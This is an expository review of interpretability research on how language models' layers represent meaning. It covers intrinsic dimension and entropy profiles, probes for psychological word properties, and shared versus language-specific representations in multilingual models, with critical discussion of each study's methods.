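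Their evidence on language is preliminary. In Llama-2-70B, the intrinsic dimension has three peaks and two valleys. At the first valley, at a relative depth of 0.3, film-review sentences were most likely to have neighbours with the same sentiment. This depth would lie inside the peak of most of the smaller models that Cheng and colleagues studied, so the two papers disagree less about which layers have the best embeddings than about whether the intrinsic dimension is high or low there.

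Cheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to differences in method. They used the last token and trained classifiers, whereas Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and used nearest neighbours.

The choice of classifier could explain much of the difference between the two sets of results. Suppose hidden states vary equally in 20 independent directions, one of which represents sentiment. A linear probe can read that direction and ignore the other 19, but nearest neighbours depend on all 20, so two neighbouring texts may well differ in sentiment. If later layers shrink the other directions, the intrinsic dimension falls and neighbours agree on sentiment more often, although the probe's score stays the same. Meaning could therefore become readable during the peak but dominate the distances only in the valley. Both sets of results fit this account, since the probe scores of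 Cheng and colleagues remain high after the peak.

The effect of averaging is harder to judge. Valeriani and colleagues tested it on a convolutional image network, where averaging over positions lowered the dimension but preserved the overall shape of the profile. Averaging might matter more in a language decoder, because the average includes early tokens that had no access to the rest of the text. Neither paper tested each kind of hidden state with each kind of classifier on the same language model, so how much each choice contributes is still unknown.

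### Brain recordings and multiple-choice answers

In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) correlated the dimension of a model's layers with how accurately each layer predicts brain activity. Three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. For each layer, Cheng and Antonello trained a linear regression to predict the activity at each small location in the brain from the model's hidden states for the same words.

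Besides GRIDE, they used two linear measures. One counts the principal components (the main directions of variation) needed to account for 99 per cent of the variance. The other, the participation ratio, is high when the variance is spread evenly over many directions.

| Dimension measure | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIDE | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Principal components | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
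| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

In OPT-1.3B, the representations at layer 17 predict brain activity best. The error in predicting the next token, measured with the tuned lens, drops sharply from the same layer onwards. Cheng and Antonello infer that the model first builds an abstract description of the text and then turns to predicting the next token. The change is more gradual in Pythia. The match between a layer's intrinsic dimension and how well it predicts brain activity is weakest in the primary auditory cortex, which processes basic properties of sound. This is expected if intrinsic dimension reflects more abstract features.

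Two smooth curves that both rise and fall will often correlate strongly, so the figures in the table are weaker evidence than they seem. The evidence from training is stronger. In Pythia-6.9B, the dimension peak moves during training and settles at layer 13, where brain prediction is also best. However, a higher dimension gives a regression more independent directions to use, whatever those directions represent. The study therefore supports a link between dimension and useful information but does not establish that the information is abstract.

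In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) looked for a similar phase change in 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. At each layer, they estimated the dimension at the last token and converted the same internal vector into scores for the answer letters, as the logit lens does. In most models, the correct answer became readable at the dimension peak or slightly after it. Larger models tended to reach the peak earlier, and adding solved examples to the prompt made the rise and fall steeper.

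This peak differs slightly from the one Cheng and colleagues measured. It is clearest in the MLP's output, which is only one of the additions to the residual stream, and the hidden states change more gradually. Given the limits of the logit lens, an answer that first becomes readable at the peak may have been present earlier.

### Middle layers as text embeddings

Search engines and other programs often represent a whole text as one vector, called an embedding, to compare texts by meaning. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) asked which layer provides the best embeddings. They tested Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which processes text step by step without attention. They also tested LLM2Vec, a group of decoders that other researchers had modified so that every token can attend to the whole text.

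The embeddings were tested on 32 English tasks from a standard benchmark. Ten were classification tasks, such as recognising an emotion or the purpose of a request. The others were grouping texts by topic, ranking search results, finding duplicates and judging how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last layer. The average gain was between 2 and 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had already reported gains of at least 2 per cent for Pythia-410M, a small Mamba model and LLM2Vec.

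The type of test could again explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose probes for sentiment and toxicity did about as well in late layers as in middle ones. Most of the 32 tasks compare embeddings by distance, as Valeriani and colleagues did, whereas a probe is a classifier trained to pick out one property. Late layers may retain the meaning of a text but add so much information about the next token that distances no longer reflect that meaning well. The middle layers would then do better because meaning is more prominent in their hidden states, even if late layers contain just as much of it.

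To explain the advantage, Skean and colleagues calculated matrix-based entropy at each layer. They formed a table of the similarities between all the hidden states in a set and extracted its eigenvalues, which state how much of the total lies along each independent direction. If pᵢ is the share of direction i, then

entropy = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

If four directions each have a share of 0.25, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If one direction has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. Comparisons of base and fine-tuned models also use effective rank, a similar measure.

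Prompt entropy is computed over the tokens of one text, and dataset entropy over a set of texts, each represented by one averaged vector. The best-known result is that prompt entropy in Pythia drops steeply in the middle layers and recovers towards the output. The dip is deeper in larger Pythia models. BERT's prompt entropy stays high in all layers, and Mamba's curve is flatter than Pythia's.

Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as compression that discards irrelevant detail and attribute it to training on next-token prediction. They found a similar dip in a transformer that predicts the next patch of an image, but not in four image transformers trained on other tasks. Mamba complicates this explanation because it also learns to predict the next token. BERT complicates the link between compression and embedding quality, because its middle layers produce better embeddings than its last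 layer even though it has no marked dip.

### Compression within one text, expansion across texts

The entropy dip covers roughly the same depths as the dimension peak, so the middle layers seem to compress and expand at the same time. The two results probably differ because prompt entropy describes the spread of all the tokens within one text, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured the spread of the last tokens across thousands of texts.

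The first token of the text has a large effect on prompt entropy. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied six decoders and found that its hidden state becomes extremely long in the middle layers, often by a factor of 1,000 or more. Let c be the squared length of this hidden state divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that the largest direction must have a share of at least

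c / (c + 1)

and usually slightly more. In a text of 100 tokens, if the first hidden state is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, c is about 10,000 and the share is at least 0.9999. The entropy is then close to 0, however varied the other 99 tokens are.

An intervention supports this explanation. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama-3-8B, that token's hidden state no longer became unusually long, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In models where the hidden state grows in several steps, they had to intervene at each step to remove the dip entirely. Because one token can produce the dip alone, it is weak evidence that the middle layers discard detail from the text. Cheng and colleagues' measurements of intrinsic dimension avoid this problem because they use only the last token.

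The two measures also respond differently to training and to corrupted text. During Pythia's training, the intrinsic dimension grows at every layer, while prompt entropy falls in the middle layers. Shuffling a text lowers the dimension, but replacing tokens with random ones raises prompt entropy, especially in the first few layers.

The participation ratio allows a more direct comparison. It is essentially a version of matrix-based entropy, expressed as an effective number of directions, but Cheng and Antonello calculated it across texts. In the three OPT models, it rises and falls with brain prediction, much as GRIDE does. This suggests that the choice of hidden states matters more than the choice of formula. However, Pythia does not follow the pattern, and none of these papers measures both dimension and prompt entropy on the same texts, so their compatibility is still an inference, although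 a well-supported one.

The distinction also matters when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. Skean and colleagues found higher prompt entropy in Qwen 2.5-Math than in Qwen 2.5 and suggested that training on worked solutions helps a model preserve context. The maths model had also received additional training on mathematical text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of worked solutions. Of two LLM2Vec models made from Llama-3-8B, one had higher prompt entropy than the original and the other had lower. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports that matrix entropy also falls and then rises in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, with late maxima at about layers 27 and 28, but it does not compare them with their base models. In these comparisons, a change in the length of the first token's hidden state could shift the entropy even if fine-tuning left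 the representation of the rest of the text unchanged. Repeating the calculation without the first token would show whether the rest of the representation had changed.

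## Fifty-eight word properties in ten models

Tikhomirova and Wulff asked at which layers a linear probe can best read word properties that psychologists measure, such as how pleasant a word is or how strongly it evokes a smell. They released the study in January 2026 and presented it as a conference poster that May. The layer at which a property seemed to peak depended heavily on how they obtained the word's vector, but the properties peaked in much the same order whichever method they used.

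### The words, the ratings and the models

The 58 properties come from psychNorms, a database of values that earlier studies had collected for English words. Hussain, Mata and colleagues built it in *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* (2024) by screening 3,056 articles and adding two existing collections, for a total of 292 properties. Tikhomirova and Wulff took the 58 that cover the most words and chose 9,966 words with as few missing values as possible, about half of them nouns.

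Sixteen of the properties come from text collections. Ten are word frequencies, and the other six measure how varied a word's contexts are, mostly by counting the documents that contain it. Most of the remaining 42 come from people's responses. Some are ratings, such as concreteness on a scale from 1 to 5. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the scores for "bicycle" (4.89) and "justice" (1.45). Each rating is an average over many people, and *Machine individuality* (2026) reports about 19 per word for the sensory ratings. Other properties measure performance, such as how quickly people recognise a string of letters as a word, or how accurately they classify a word as concrete or abstract.

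The five encoders are BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa-v3, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3. Each has 24 layers, hidden states of 1,024 numbers and between 304 and 570 million parameters. The five decoders are Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-24B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, with 24 to 64 layers and 14 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest decoder is about 25 times as large as the largest encoder, so differences between the two groups may reflect size as well as architecture. The models also differ in training. For example, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3 are embedding models, and the Gemma model is instruction-tuned. Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

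### The probe and its control

For every property, model, layer and kind of vector, they fitted a ridge regression. This is a linear probe that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + α · Σ wⱼ²

where yᵢ is the human value for word i, hᵢ is the word's vector and w is the list of weights. The second part penalises large weights, with α between 1,000 and 10,000. The penalty matters because each probe trained on only 3,200 words, while four of the five decoders have hidden states of more than 5,000 numbers. With more weights than words, a regression without a penalty could fit any set of training values exactly, including shuffled ones.

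Tikhomirova and Wulff scored each probe on 800 other words and averaged 50 such scores. To get selectivity, they subtracted the R² of probes trained on shuffled values.

### A word alone, in a question and in fifty sentences

Because a word's hidden state depends on the surrounding text, Tikhomirova and Wulff compared three ways of obtaining a single vector for each word. The isolated vector comes from a text that contains only the word. The template vector comes from the word's position in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" The averaged vector is the mean over 50 sentences from a large collection of web text:

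averaged vector at layer ℓ = (1/50) · Σ (hidden state of the word in sentence i at layer ℓ)

If the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, each method also averages over the pieces.

Context raised median selectivity by 0.112 and helped with all 58 properties. Averaged vectors did only slightly better than template vectors, which need one run per word instead of 50, so Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest using the template for large studies.

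Isolated vectors also gave profiles with sharper and later peaks. With context, the profiles were flatter, and selectivity stayed at 80 to 90 per cent of its peak over large parts of the network, so the exact position of the peak means little. Tikhomirova and Wulff judge that changing the method alters the profiles about as much as changing the model or architecture. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to method for whole texts. In Llama-3-8B, a probe for the concept of ambition did better at most layers with an average over all tokens than with the last token, and the gap narrowed with depth.

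Tikhomirova and Wulff take the gain as evidence that these properties need contextual processing before a linear probe can read them. The template result makes this less certain, because the question is the same for all 9,966 words and so adds no information about any of them. Some of the gain may come from the isolated vectors being unusual. In RoBERTa and the decoders, isolated words already do worse at the first layer, where context has had little chance to act. The tokenizer is a likely reason, since these models generally use one token for "hammer" after a space and a different token, or several, for "hammer" at the start of a text. In a decoder that adds no start marker, the first token of an isolated word is also the first token of the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the hidden-state vector of that token becomes extremely long in the middle layers. Putting a few neutral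 words before each isolated word would show how much of the gain remains.

### The last fifth of the layers

No property had its highest selectivity in the final layer of any model. Tikhomirova and Wulff also counted how often a property's best layer in a model was in the last fifth of the network, and measured how far scores in that fifth fell below the best layer's score.

| Last fifth of the layers | Decoders | Encoders |
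|---|---|---|
| Share of best layers, by selectivity | 0.86% | 7.41% |
| Share of best layers, by R² | 0.52% | 29.66% |
| Average drop in selectivity | 0.070 | 0.054 |
| Average drop in R² | 0.051 | 0.027 |

If the best layers were spread evenly, about 20 per cent of them would be in the last fifth. The decoders are far below that on both measures, so their late layers are a poor place to read these properties with a linear probe. For the encoders, the result depends on the control. By R² alone, more than 20 per cent of their best layers are in the last fifth.

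The difference between the two measures implies that the probes fit shuffled values less badly in the encoders' late layers than in their middle ones. Selectivity subtracts the shuffled score from the real one, and subtracting −0.1 adds less than subtracting −0.3. Late layers therefore have lower selectivity even when probes predict the real values from them just as well, so lower selectivity is a weak reason to avoid an encoder's late layers.

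### The order of the properties

To compare depths, Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated the centre of mass of each property's selectivity profile. The table shows where eight of the 58 properties rank by this measure, from 1 (earliest) to 58 (latest).

| Property | Place with template vectors | Place with averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in British subtitles | 4 | 8 |
| Speed of recognising the written word | 17 | 16 |
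| Age at which people learned the word | 18 | 22 |
| Concreteness | 26 | 33 |
| Social relevance | 41 | 35 |
| Pleasantness (valence) | 50 | 46 |
| Association with smell | 56 | 57 |
| Accuracy of judging it concrete or abstract | 58 | 58 |

With averaged vectors, the first 14 properties are all counts of how often a word occurs or how many documents contain it, and emotional and sensory properties are mostly in the last third. The two orders are very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 over all 58 properties. Isolated vectors agree less well, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between the isolated and template orders when Tikhomirova and Wulff grouped the properties into 17 categories. Frequency came first and the concrete-or-abstract judgement last in both, but familiarity moved from 16th place to 8th. The order therefore changes much less with the method than the peaks do, although only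 its two ends are really stable.

Other work points to a similar progression. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2026) found that a word's identity is prominent in early layers and weakens with depth, while its inflection remains readable throughout. In *Probing for Reading Times* (2026), early layers were better than surprisal at predicting how long readers' eyes first rest on a word, but surprisal was better at predicting total reading time.

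The order of the properties is also similar across models, at least by selectivity. With averaged vectors, Tikhomirova and Wulff report rank correlations above 0.30 for every pair of models and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same architecture. However, their figure contains two values slightly below 0.30, both involving DeBERTa, and the full range is 0.23 to 0.99. With isolated vectors, the lowest value is −0.12. The various frequency and document counts are near-duplicates, which could inflate these correlations, but Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the agreement holds without them.

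However, the agreement is much weaker without the shuffled-label control. Using R² alone, the correlations between models for averaged vectors range from −0.65 to 0.98. DeBERTa's order correlates negatively with those of all nine other models, and GPT-OSS's order correlates negatively with those of all five encoders.

The control could itself produce some of the agreement. Shuffling removes any link between the values and the words, so at a given layer the shuffled score should be nearly the same for every property. Subtracting it adds the same curve to all 58 profiles, and that curve shifts weak profiles more than strong ones. Take an invented model with four layers and two properties whose R² profiles have the same shape, one four times as pronounced as the other:

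| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong property, R² | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Weak property, R² | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Both, shuffled values | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 | |
| Strong property, selectivity | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Weak property, selectivity | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

Selectivity puts the weak property later, although its depth is the same. If the same properties are hard to read in every model, this would make the models' orders look more similar than they are.

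It cannot explain the whole order, because averaging over the models gives a similar order by R². Frequency and document counts again come first, and valence, dominance (how much a word suggests control) and the concrete-or-abstract judgement come last. The general tendency for usage properties to rank above emotional ones is therefore fairly well supported, but the claim that each model follows it is less certain.

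The agreement between models on these properties does not extend to every distinction of meaning. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) trained probes to tell idiomatic sentences from conventional ones in two models with a billion parameters each. In Llama-3.2-1B, the difference was weak in the early layers and clear from the middle onwards. In Gemma-3-1B, it was clearest at the input and in the early layers, then faded.

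### What a rating of a single word leaves out

A rating gives a word one value for all its uses, but a hidden state represents the word in a particular text. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) gave four decoders a sentence and asked how concrete one of its nouns was. They trained a small nonlinear probe to predict the noun's standard rating from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model. When they left out the sentence and asked about the noun alone, the correlation was 0.98 in all four.

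When the words were presented without a sentence, the correlation was high from the earliest layers and stayed high, but when they were presented in sentences, it peaked early and then declined. The correlation could decline even if the later layers keep their information about concreteness. In one of the test sentences, for example, a policy puts a "roof" on salaries, and a layer that represents this meaning well should give a prediction far from the rating for "roof" as part of a house. In 500 pairs of sentences that used the same noun literally and figuratively, Ghosh and Jiang found that the predictions for the two uses were already separating at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and remained separate through the final layer.

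Averaging over 50 sentences blurs the senses of a word, much as a rating does. This may partly explain why averaged vectors scored highest, and it means that their profiles describe a word's typical meaning. A test of meaning in context can give its best results at a different depth. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues (2024) used a task of judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and found the best results at about layers 6 to 8 of the 32 in Llama-2.

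In *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026), probes on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 could separate the most abstract words from the most concrete ones in shallow layers. Finer distinctions were harder, especially between words near the abstract end of the scale, and accuracy generally peaked in the middle layers.

A linear probe can also miss a property that the hidden state contains in another form. People's accuracy at judging whether a word is concrete or abstract is a plausible example. It should be high for both "bicycle" and "justice" and low for words in between, so it would be a U-shaped function of concreteness. Even a linear probe that recovers concreteness perfectly cannot produce that curve from it, because a linear function of concreteness is a straight line. The property's last place may therefore be weak evidence about where the model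 represents concreteness.

A concreteness profile measures how well a probe can predict which words people consider tangible, not how abstract a layer's representations are. Surface cues can help the probe. English nouns ending in "-ness" or "-ity" are usually abstract, so a probe could give a new word a low concreteness rating from its spelling alone. A test of abstraction has to change a text's form while keeping its meaning, as *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) does by comparing English sentences with Russian paraphrases.

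## The same meaning in different languages

Translation changes almost all of a text's surface features but keeps its meaning. English and Chinese use different scripts, so if a layer represents "flower" and "花" in the same way, spelling cannot explain the similarity. Related languages provide weaker evidence because they spell some words the same way, such as "water" in English and Dutch.

In many models, the hidden states for a text and its translation are most alike in the middle layers. Researchers disagree about whether these layers represent the text in English or in a form common to all languages, and about how much information about the original language they retain.

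### English words in the middle of Llama-2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied the three Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers. English makes up 89.7 per cent of their training text and Chinese 0.13 per cent. For the Chinese tests, Wendler and colleagues chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, and wrote prompts with only one obvious next word.

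Wendler and colleagues used three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt contains four foreign words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word for the model to translate. In the repetition task, the model has to copy a Chinese word, and in the cloze task it has to fill in the word missing from a Chinese sentence. At every layer, they applied the logit lens to the last token of the prompt and recorded the probability of the correct Chinese word and of its English equivalent. They avoided the tuned lens because its trained correction could turn an English reading in the middle layers into a Chinese one.

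One prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". In Llama-2-7B, the lens shows "flower" in the intermediate layers and "花" at the end. The averages for translation into Chinese in the 70B model show three phases:

| Layers | Relative depth | Entropy of the lens reading | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | up to 0.50 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
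| 41–70 | 0.51–0.88 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | 0.89–1.00 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

An entropy of 14 bits equals an even choice among about 16,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so the lens gives almost no information about the next word in the first half of the network. An entropy of 1 to 2 bits equals an even choice among two to four tokens.

The cloze task gave the same pattern. In the repetition task, the Chinese word rose alongside the English one, but in German, French and Russian the English word still rose first. Wendler and colleagues suggest the tokenizer may explain the difference, since all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13 per cent of the Russian ones.

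### English or shared concepts

The simplest reading is that Llama-2 translates a text into English, processes it and translates the result back. Wendler and colleagues prefer a second reading, in which the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no particular language but lie closer to English words because of the training data. Logit lens results are consistent with both readings, because the method can only return tokens from the vocabulary. Even a language-neutral representation of a flower would be closest to some word, and in Llama-2 that word would probably be English.

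Wendler and colleagues base their preference on token energy, which measures how closely a hidden state aligns with the vectors that the output step uses to score tokens:

token energy² = (average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token vectors) / (average squared cosine among the token vectors)

A typical token vector would score about 100 per cent. The score of 20 per cent up to layer 70 means much of the hidden state has little direct effect on the next-token scores, which leaves room for other information. However, that information could still be in an English form. Wendler and colleagues report token energy only for translation into Chinese, so it is unclear whether an English text would score higher.

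Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for the first reading. They had four models write sentences in other languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit-lens readings. In Mandarin, where shared spellings are not a concern, the English equivalent appeared for 71 per cent of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya, words such as articles and prepositions rarely did.

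Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a vector to the hidden states. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the language the model was writing in. If the representation were fully neutral between languages, the two should have worked about equally well. This result is good evidence that English has a special status, but weaker evidence of a translation step, because English sentences may give a more accurate vector for a concept when a model has seen far more English.

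In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found a smaller advantage for English. When they steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text in Llama-3, vectors from English words worked about as well as vectors from words in the text's own language.

In Llama-3, when the input was Chinese, the English equivalent of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32. In Baichuan-2, whose training data is mostly Chinese, English text instead produced Chinese readings in the middle layers. The language read from the middle layers therefore depends on the training mixture, although the Baichuan-2 result alone would also fit a model that translates everything into Chinese.

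BLOOM was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, and no language clearly dominated its middle layers. However, the lens works poorly on BLOOM, and the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Wu and colleagues ran a more informative test without the lens. They compared the last hidden states of 5,260 English sentences with those of their Chinese translations, then subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs. The remaining similarity was highest in the middle layers of BLOOM, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Baichuan-2. A model can therefore represent translations similarly even if no single language dominated its training data.

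### Copying a concept between prompts

A third possibility is that a model represents each concept separately for each language. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) argues that models process a text internally in the language it was written in, partly because GPT and Gemini models answered questions better in the original language than in English translation. These scores don't show what happens in individual layers, and a translation can lose details that a question depends on.

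Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested separate representations directly with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. One prompt asked Llama-2-7B to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the other to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues copied the hidden state of the last token at one layer from the first prompt into the second, then let the model finish. Over 200 such pairs, the most probable output depended on the layer:

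| Layer copied (numbered 0–31) | Output | What the copy changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | neither |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian | output language |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian | output language and concept |

At the last token, the model therefore represents the output language before the concept. This order is specific to that position and task. The concept is already present at the word itself, and attention later moves it to the last token. Dumas and colleagues also cite a study of factual recall that found the opposite order.

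They then copied the hidden states of the word itself, averaged over five prompts with different input and output languages. If the hidden state is the sum of a concept part and a language part,

average = concept + average of the language parts

and the concept survives. If each language has its own representation of "book", the average should be a mixture that the model cannot use. In fact, the average made the correct Chinese word more probable than a copy from a single prompt did. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the benefit came from mixing languages. Averages also improved performance in the other models they tested, including Llama-2-70B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

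This is strong evidence against separate representations for each language, at least for simple words, but it does not show whether the shared representations are English or language-neutral. If the model converted all five input words into an English form, averaging their representations would work equally well because the five would be similar.

### Arithmetic, code and images

Wu and colleagues extended the comparison from languages to other kinds of input. In Llama-3, the hidden states for "5+3" resembled those for "five plus three", possibly because the individual symbols have similar meanings. But "5+3" was also more similar to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value, even though the two sums share no numbers.

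A test with logical formulas controls for shared words more strictly. Wu and colleagues paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with formulas stating who sold what to whom. They compared each correct formula with a version that had the two names swapped. The two formulas contain the same words, but the correct one's hidden state was more similar to the sentence's. BLOOM was the exception, with results not much better than chance.

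The lens readings for code follow the same pattern as those for Chinese. After a comma in a Python list, the middle layers of Llama-2 favour the English word "and", while the final layers favour the code that comes next. The match is looser for images. When the image-and-text model LLaVA received single-colour images, the closest token was the colour's name at most a little over 20 per cent of the time.

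Interventions suggest that the models use these shared representations. In expressions such as "4=1+3", Wu and colleagues took the difference between the vectors for two English number words and added it to the hidden state after the plus sign. At the most effective strength, the models produced "4=1+2+1" or its equivalent in over 90 per cent of cases, adding the final number needed to keep the sum correct. These interventions were at layer 25 of Llama-3 and layer 30 of Llama-2, both late in a 32-layer network. A similar intervention on code, at layer 17 of Llama-2, is better evidence about the middle layers. It changed how the model completed a call to a Python function in up to 67 per cent of 159 cases.

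### Shared and language-specific features

Instead of comparing whole hidden states, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, counted features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They obtained the features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reproduces the output of the MLPs. They took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations written by Claude, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each text. For each layer, they calculated

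overlap = features active in both texts / features active in at least one

If 60 features are active in the English text, 50 in the French one and 22 in both, the overlap is 22 / 88 = 0.25. Pairs of unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages served as a baseline.

Feature overlap between translations was highest in the middle layers, while features at the beginning and end of the model were highly language-specific. Overlap was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially when the two languages had different scripts. In a summary of the work, Anthropic reported that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on several mixtures of languages. They also found highly similar features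 across languages, and found that later layers decoded these in language-specific ways.

In preliminary work, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025, *Circuits Updates*) found that the overlap also rises with the length of the text. In paired English and French paragraphs, the last sentences usually had more features in common than the first ones. Unrelated sentences had fewer in common later on, so the increase is not merely due to longer texts adding features that are active everywhere. They infer that the model represents meaning more fully once it has more context.

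To examine how the shared features work, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt. In all three cases, the model answered with an opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. Replacing a group of early features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

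English still had an advantage, because the shared features were connected more strongly to English output words than to words in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output. This supports the interpretation Wendler and colleagues prefer, using evidence from features that are active in several languages rather than from the nearest word in the vocabulary.

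Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for features specific to a single language. They studied 15 languages, using sparse autoencoders for the MLP outputs in all 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. A feature had to be active on more than 10 per cent of a language's tokens and in at least 98 per cent of its examples, and be less than half as frequent in every other language. For example, a feature active on 40 per cent of Spanish tokens and 15 per cent of Portuguese tokens could count as Spanish, but if it were active on 25 per cent of Portuguese tokens, it would count as shared.

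Only 540 of about two million features met these conditions.

| Languages that share the feature | Layers where most such features lie |
|---|---|
| 1 | middle to late |
| 2–8 | middle to late |
| 9–15 | early to middle |

Single-language features were distributed similarly in Gemma 2. Adding these features to the MLP outputs could shift the model's output into their language. Suppressing them made that language harder for the model to predict and had relatively little effect on the others.

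This agrees with the measurements on Claude near the output but appears to conflict with them in the early layers, where Andrylie and colleagues found few language-specific features. Different definitions could explain the conflict. A feature for one French word lowers the overlap between a French text and its translation, but is active on far too few tokens to meet the 10 per cent threshold. Early layers could therefore contain many features for particular words and few for a language as a whole. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* also reports that shared features dominate the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, and that the middle layers are mixed.

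### Language information in the middle layers

A model can represent meaning that is shared across languages and still keep track of which language the text is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained linear classifiers to recognise about 200 languages from a sentence's averaged hidden states in Llama-3.2-1B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. For Spanish, the score rose from 0.93 at the first layer to 0.97 in the middle layers.

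Another experiment shows that not all of this information comes from the words themselves, though they could supply some of it, since a hidden state in the middle layers still reflects the current word. Martins and Dunn used strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). When they put a clearly Portuguese sentence before such a string, the hidden states of the same words moved towards those of Portuguese text, and they moved more in the middle layers than in the first and last ones.

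They also conclude that language, rather than content, is the main factor organising the hidden states at every layer. Their evidence is that, for about 99 per cent of Spanish, Portuguese and French sentences with matching content, the hidden state was closest to the average for the sentence's own language. But averaging over many sentences removes most differences in meaning, so this test can detect a language difference without showing that it is large.

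Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for meaning, which ranges from −10 to 10, and one for language, which is 0 for Spanish and 1 for Portuguese. Every sentence is closer to its own language's average than to the other's, even though its translation is only 1 away and most other sentences are much farther. A better test would be whether a sentence is closer to its translation than to unrelated sentences in its own language. The similarity scores of Wu and colleagues do not test this either, because their mismatched pairs also combined two languages.

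How much a model's representations are shared between languages depends on its training. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found almost no sharing of concepts between English and Mandarin in GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English text, but more in multilingual Llama and Qwen models. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) notes that little is known about how shared representations develop during training, partly because few developers of multilingual models release intermediate versions.

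A second training language can also change how a model represents English. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared the positions of English concepts in 12-layer models trained on two languages. The effect of the second language was small at the input, largest on average in the middle layers and smaller again towards the output. Languages may have most in common in the middle layers, but what they share there varies between models.

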